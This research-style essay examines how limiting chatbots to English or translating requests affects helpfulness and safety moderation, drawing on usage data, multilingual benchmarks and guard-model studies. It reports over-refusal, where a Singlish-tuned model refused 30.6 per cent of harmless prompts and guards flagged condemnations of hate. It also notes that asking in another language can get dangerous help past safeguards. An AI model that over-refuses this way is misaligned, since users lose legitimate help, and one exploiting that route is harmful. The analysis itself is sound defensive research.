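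The best public data on what people ask chatbots come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and used a model to sort one message from each into 24 categories. The table groups those categories and gives low and high estimates of how many messages depend on their language. All figures are percentages of messages.

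| Use | Share of messages | Counted in low estimate | Counted in high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Other writing | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 28.3 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Seeking information | 21.3 | 0 | 21.3 |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Images, small talk and everything else | 14.7 | 0 | 0 |
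| Total | 100 | 15.1 | 77.7 |

The low estimate counts only requests to work on particular wording. A few of these would mean the same in any language, such as a request to shorten a dull report. But the estimate leaves out every language lesson and personal letter, so it's probably too low. The high estimate is certainly too high, because it counts a question about photosynthesis as dependent on the user's language.

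Whether most requests are language-independent therefore depends on those for practical guidance and information, which together make up half of all messages. Even counting every writing request as language-dependent, most messages are language-independent if fewer than 44 per cent of the guidance and information messages are tied to a language or place.

Nobody has measured that share directly, but Global MMLU (Singh et al., 2025) offers a rough substitute. It had people label questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found that about 28 per cent needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. If the same were true of guidance and information messages, those messages would add 14 points, bringing the share of all messages that depend on language to between 29 and 42 per cent. That is only a guess. MMLU is an American test, and about 85 per cent of its questions that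 need geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. Questions from a user in Nairobi about rent, school fees or medicines probably need local knowledge more often than exam questions do.

The mix of requests also changes quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent of messages, while information-seeking rose from 14 to 24 per cent. The share of requests that depend on exact wording has therefore fallen, though the share that depend on where the user is may have risen.

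The share of requests that mean the same in any language also differs between services. About 40 per cent of work-related ChatGPT messages were for writing, so an office assistant limited to English would probably lose more helpfulness than the general figures suggest. A coding assistant would lose less. Programming accounted for only 4.2 per cent of all ChatGPT messages, but Chatterji and colleagues note that Anthropic reported 33 per cent for work-related conversations with Claude.

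### Why requests in other languages may differ

These percentages cover messages in all languages together. Limiting a service to English doesn't make it less helpful for requests already in English, so the loss depends on what people ask for in other languages. In WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that only about 53 per cent of the exchanges were in English. The chatbot's users may not be typical.

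Language-dependent requests are probably more common among messages that aren't in English, because people who speak only English rarely need a translation. If half of all messages were in other languages and every translation request came from that half, translation would make up 9 per cent of that half, compared with 4.5 per cent of all messages. A translate-first pipeline can handle these requests badly. When a Spanish speaker asks for an email to a landlord in English, the model writes the email in English and the pipeline then translates it into Spanish.

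Bilingual people also choose which language to write in. Suppose a group of them has 100 requests, 30 of which depend on their own language. If they write half of the other 70 in English, because they're used to reading about software or science in English, 65 requests remain in their own language. Of those 65, 46 per cent depend on the language, compared with 30 per cent of the original 100.

People who know no English can't make that choice, so they have to ask for everything in their own language, including algebra and spreadsheet formulas. That brings the share back down. The share could therefore differ a lot between, for example, Dutch speakers, many of whom know English well, and speakers of a language who mostly don't. A company could measure the share for each language by sorting its own messages by language before applying the same 24 categories.

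### Local knowledge in the local language

Translating a question about a place can remove the clue to where the user lives. It may also make a local fact harder for the model to recall, if the model learned that fact in the original language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mainly from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries. GPT-5.5 translated them into English and sorted them into four kinds. The table shows how many percentage points higher four commercial models scored on the original questions than on the translations.

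| Kind of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as physics | 5.6 | 2.7 | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| Answer varies by country, such as speed limits | 8.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Local fact that is widely documented | 4.7 | 3.6 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| Local fact found mainly in local sources | 11.9 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Even on physics questions, scores usually fell a little in English, presumably because of translation errors. They fell about as much on widely documented local facts, such as major historical events. On facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or traditional instruments, they fell between 5 and 8 points more than on physics. The larger losses therefore come from a lack of English sources on the subject, not merely from asking about another country.

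Open models mostly showed the opposite pattern, with 18 of 20 doing better in English on local facts of both kinds. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 35.4 per cent of the questions about poorly documented local facts in English and 29.5 per cent in the original language. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The model's weakness in the original language outweighed any advantage that language gave it in recalling the facts. Models could not give some facts in either language, especially in questions from Ghana and Nigeria.

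Language also corresponds only roughly to place. Asking in Spanish helped more than average with questions about Cuba and Bolivia, and less with questions about Panama and Uruguay, though all four are Spanish-speaking countries.

The exact figures are uncertain because nobody checked all the English translations, and people who sorted a sample of the questions agreed with GPT-5.5 on 76 per cent of them.

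Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate a model's general command of a language from its access to local knowledge. They gave about 80 models two sets of questions in English and in each of 13 other languages. One set came from Global MMLU's culture-free questions, and the other from local exams and similar sources. For each set they estimated how much better or worse a model did in the local language, then subtracted one result from the other:

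knowledge advantage = (local − English, on cultural questions) − (local − English, on culture-free questions)

These differences are in log-odds, where zero means the two languages are equal. The table groups languages by how much text is available, from least to most, and gives the average for each group.

| Languages | Effect on culture-free questions | Knowledge advantage | Effect on cultural questions |
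|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | +0.95 | −0.27 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | +0.70 | −0.26 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | +0.68 | −0.07 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.77 | +0.22 |

If a model answers a cultural question correctly half the time in English, it would be right about 43 per cent of the time in Telugu or Nepali and about 55 per cent in the best-resourced languages. Using the local language gave a knowledge advantage in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language, but in most languages the models' weaker general ability cancelled it out. If models improve in those languages, the advantage should start to show in their scores, and the case for translating local questions into English would weaken.

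But the method probably exaggerates the advantage. Translation errors made the culture-free questions harder in the local languages, because they were originally in English, and the cultural questions harder in English, because they were originally in the local languages. The subtraction adds these two penalties, so both are wrongly counted as knowledge. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which should limit the problem. *INCLUDE-2.0* avoids it because all its questions were originally written in the local language, and it still shows an advantage of several points for strong commercial models.

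### Earlier results and what they disagree about

The idea that a model might know some things better in another language predates these studies. *BertaQA* (2024) found that most models did worse in Basque than in English, even on questions about Basque culture. But one model with extra training in Basque answered those questions better in Basque and general questions better in English.

Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *Language Specific Knowledge*, found that models sometimes answered questions about cultural and social norms better when they reasoned in a language other than English, including some low-resource languages. They then built a method that chooses a suitable language for each topic and makes the model reason in it. This improved accuracy by an average of 10 per cent in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 60 to 66 per cent. Their result suggests that forcing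 a model to reason in English could make some answers worse, as could translating the request.

Other work suggests that the language of the question matters most. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), almost all the models answered Chinese and Korean questions better in the original than in English translation, including Llama 3 models, which mostly replied in English. Letting a model read the original question may preserve much of its local knowledge even if the developer requires an English answer. *MultiLoKo* (2025) also found that models often answered local questions better in the local language, with Hindi as an exception.

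*Do You Know About My Nation?* tested eight models on 49,280 questions about nine countries and found that they often answered questions about a culture better in English than in that culture's main language. This may be because the models were weak in those languages, as most open models in *INCLUDE-2.0* were.

*CARE* (2025) also found that asking in the native language helped more with questions in its "literacy" category than with cultural common sense. It saw a similar split in web searches, where English searches found better pages about everyday customs, such as whether a Chinese cinema ticket gives the start time of the film or of the trailers. Local people rarely write down what everyone around them knows, while visitors ask about it and explain it to one another.

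### Harm that depends on local language

A guard model that reads only English relies on harmful requests keeping their meaning when translated. Insults, threats and hate speech are the least likely to do so, because they often use local slang or mention a group that outsiders wouldn't recognise.

Singapore's government has tested this with Singlish, an everyday form of English that mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a small guard for text from Singapore. It reached an average F1 of 80.3 when trained only on comments from local forums, but 45.3 when trained only on public English data. Adding the English data to the local comments raised the score only to 81.5.

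On one test of Singlish, the finished guard scored 88.1, while OpenAI's and Amazon's moderation services scored 64.0 and 69.6. A language gate would probably pass much of this text as English, so a model limited to English can still receive kinds of English that its safety training didn't cover.

Tan and colleagues also added training comments that GPT-4o-mini had translated into Malay and Tamil, which made the guard worse. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that the translator had removed the offensive meaning or missed the context. A translator that made the same mistakes going into English would hide abuse from an English guard.

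Training on local data can also correct the main model, provided the data include harmless examples. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) started with a South-East Asian version of Llama 3 8B that refused only 9.3 per cent of unsafe Singlish prompts. After further training on local examples, the model refused 99.6 per cent of unsafe prompts and only 1.0 per cent of harmless ones. But when the last stage of training used only unsafe prompts, it refused 30.6 per cent of harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat local slang as a reason to refuse.

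The automatic judge marked 8.7 per cent of the best model's responses to unsafe prompts as toxic, although the model had refused nearly all of those prompts. Most of the marked responses must therefore have been refusals, which suggests a problem with the judge. It may have marked them as toxic because the model repeated offensive words while declining.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that automatic moderation often makes this kind of mistake, judging text by its words rather than by what the speaker is doing with them. They tested five open systems, from a simple word list to recent guard models, on hate speech detection in 11 languages. The examples, written or checked by native-speaking experts, included hateful statements without slurs or swearing and harmless text that looked hateful, such as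 replies that quoted an insult to condemn it.

The table shows the results for two of the guards in four languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
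| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard served Arabic speakers badly, flagging more of their harmless text than in any other language and missing more of the hate than in any language except Hindi. Both guards flagged unusually little of the harmless text in Latin-script Hindi, but their misses show that they failed to recognise much of the text at all.

Using a larger model helped more in some languages than in others. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version was much better than its 0.6-billion-parameter version at separating hateful from harmless text in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Latin-script Hindi.

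Filters also block English speakers by mistake. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of replies that condemned hate speech, and 52 per cent of the English examples of people using a reclaimed slur about themselves or their friends. Sabadin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which systems trained on common data sets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Translating a message into English doesn't solve this problem, and could create it if the translator replaces an affectionate local word with an English slur.

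All three researchers run or advise a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. But the test data and systems are public, so others can check the results. The test also used the guards for a purpose they weren't designed for, since their makers built them to judge requests to chatbots. That may explain some of the errors, but not why the same guard did so much worse in Arabic than in Spanish.

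For Latin-script Hindi, the table could even support translating text into English. Qwen3Guard missed 77.1 per cent of the hate in Hindi but only 8.6 per cent in English, so with a good translator it might catch most of what it now misses. Sabadin and colleagues didn't test this. The translator would have to read Hindi in Latin letters and reproduce insults without softening them.

### Requests that do survive translation

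Many requests mean the same in any language. An equation has the same solution in Thai as in English, and a program behaves the same whatever language its author speaks, as long as the translator leaves the code alone. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, translating questions whose answers don't depend on place changed the scores of two of the four commercial models by a point. The other two lost 2.7 and 5.6 points, though a better translator could presumably reduce those losses.

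Some kinds of harmful behaviour are also the same in every language. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a stranger who asks a child to keep their chats secret, a request that might contain no suspicious word in any language. They expect guards that recognise such behaviour to work more evenly across languages than guards that look for particular words, but they haven't tested this.

Adapting safety data to local cultures has so far improved a general guard only slightly. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) used a model to separate English safety examples that refer to a particular culture from those that would apply anywhere, such as a question about burglary. Another model rewrote the cultural examples for each target culture, changing details such as names, places and festivals, before Google Translate put them into eight languages. The guard trained on this data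 scored an average of 82.78 across several multilingual tests, compared with 81.69 for a guard trained on plain translations.

A difference of about one point suggests that most of the harm in those tests was recognisable without local knowledge. But the adaptation may also have been too shallow to help, since Joshi and colleagues found that the model sometimes changed only surface details or left the text as it was. *LionGuard 2* gained far more from real comments by Singaporeans, though its tests were also full of local slang.

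The most dangerous technical requests probably depend less on language than requests about threats or political violence do. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean, and marks which ones refer to particular places, people or institutions. Of the tasks about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, 55 per cent had no such references, compared with 35 per cent of those about political violence. These shares reflect what the test's writers chose to include, not what people ask chatbots, but the difference makes sense because politics varies from place to place in a way that chemistry doesn't.

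Little technical content depends on the language it's written in, so someone who wants dangerous technical help can ask in a language they don't speak and translate the answer back. For the same reason, a guard should still be able to recognise the harm in an English translation of the request. The main model can work from the original, so that it answers harmless requests properly. But to catch abuse in Singlish or Latin-script Hindi, an operator would need a guard trained on text from people who write that way.
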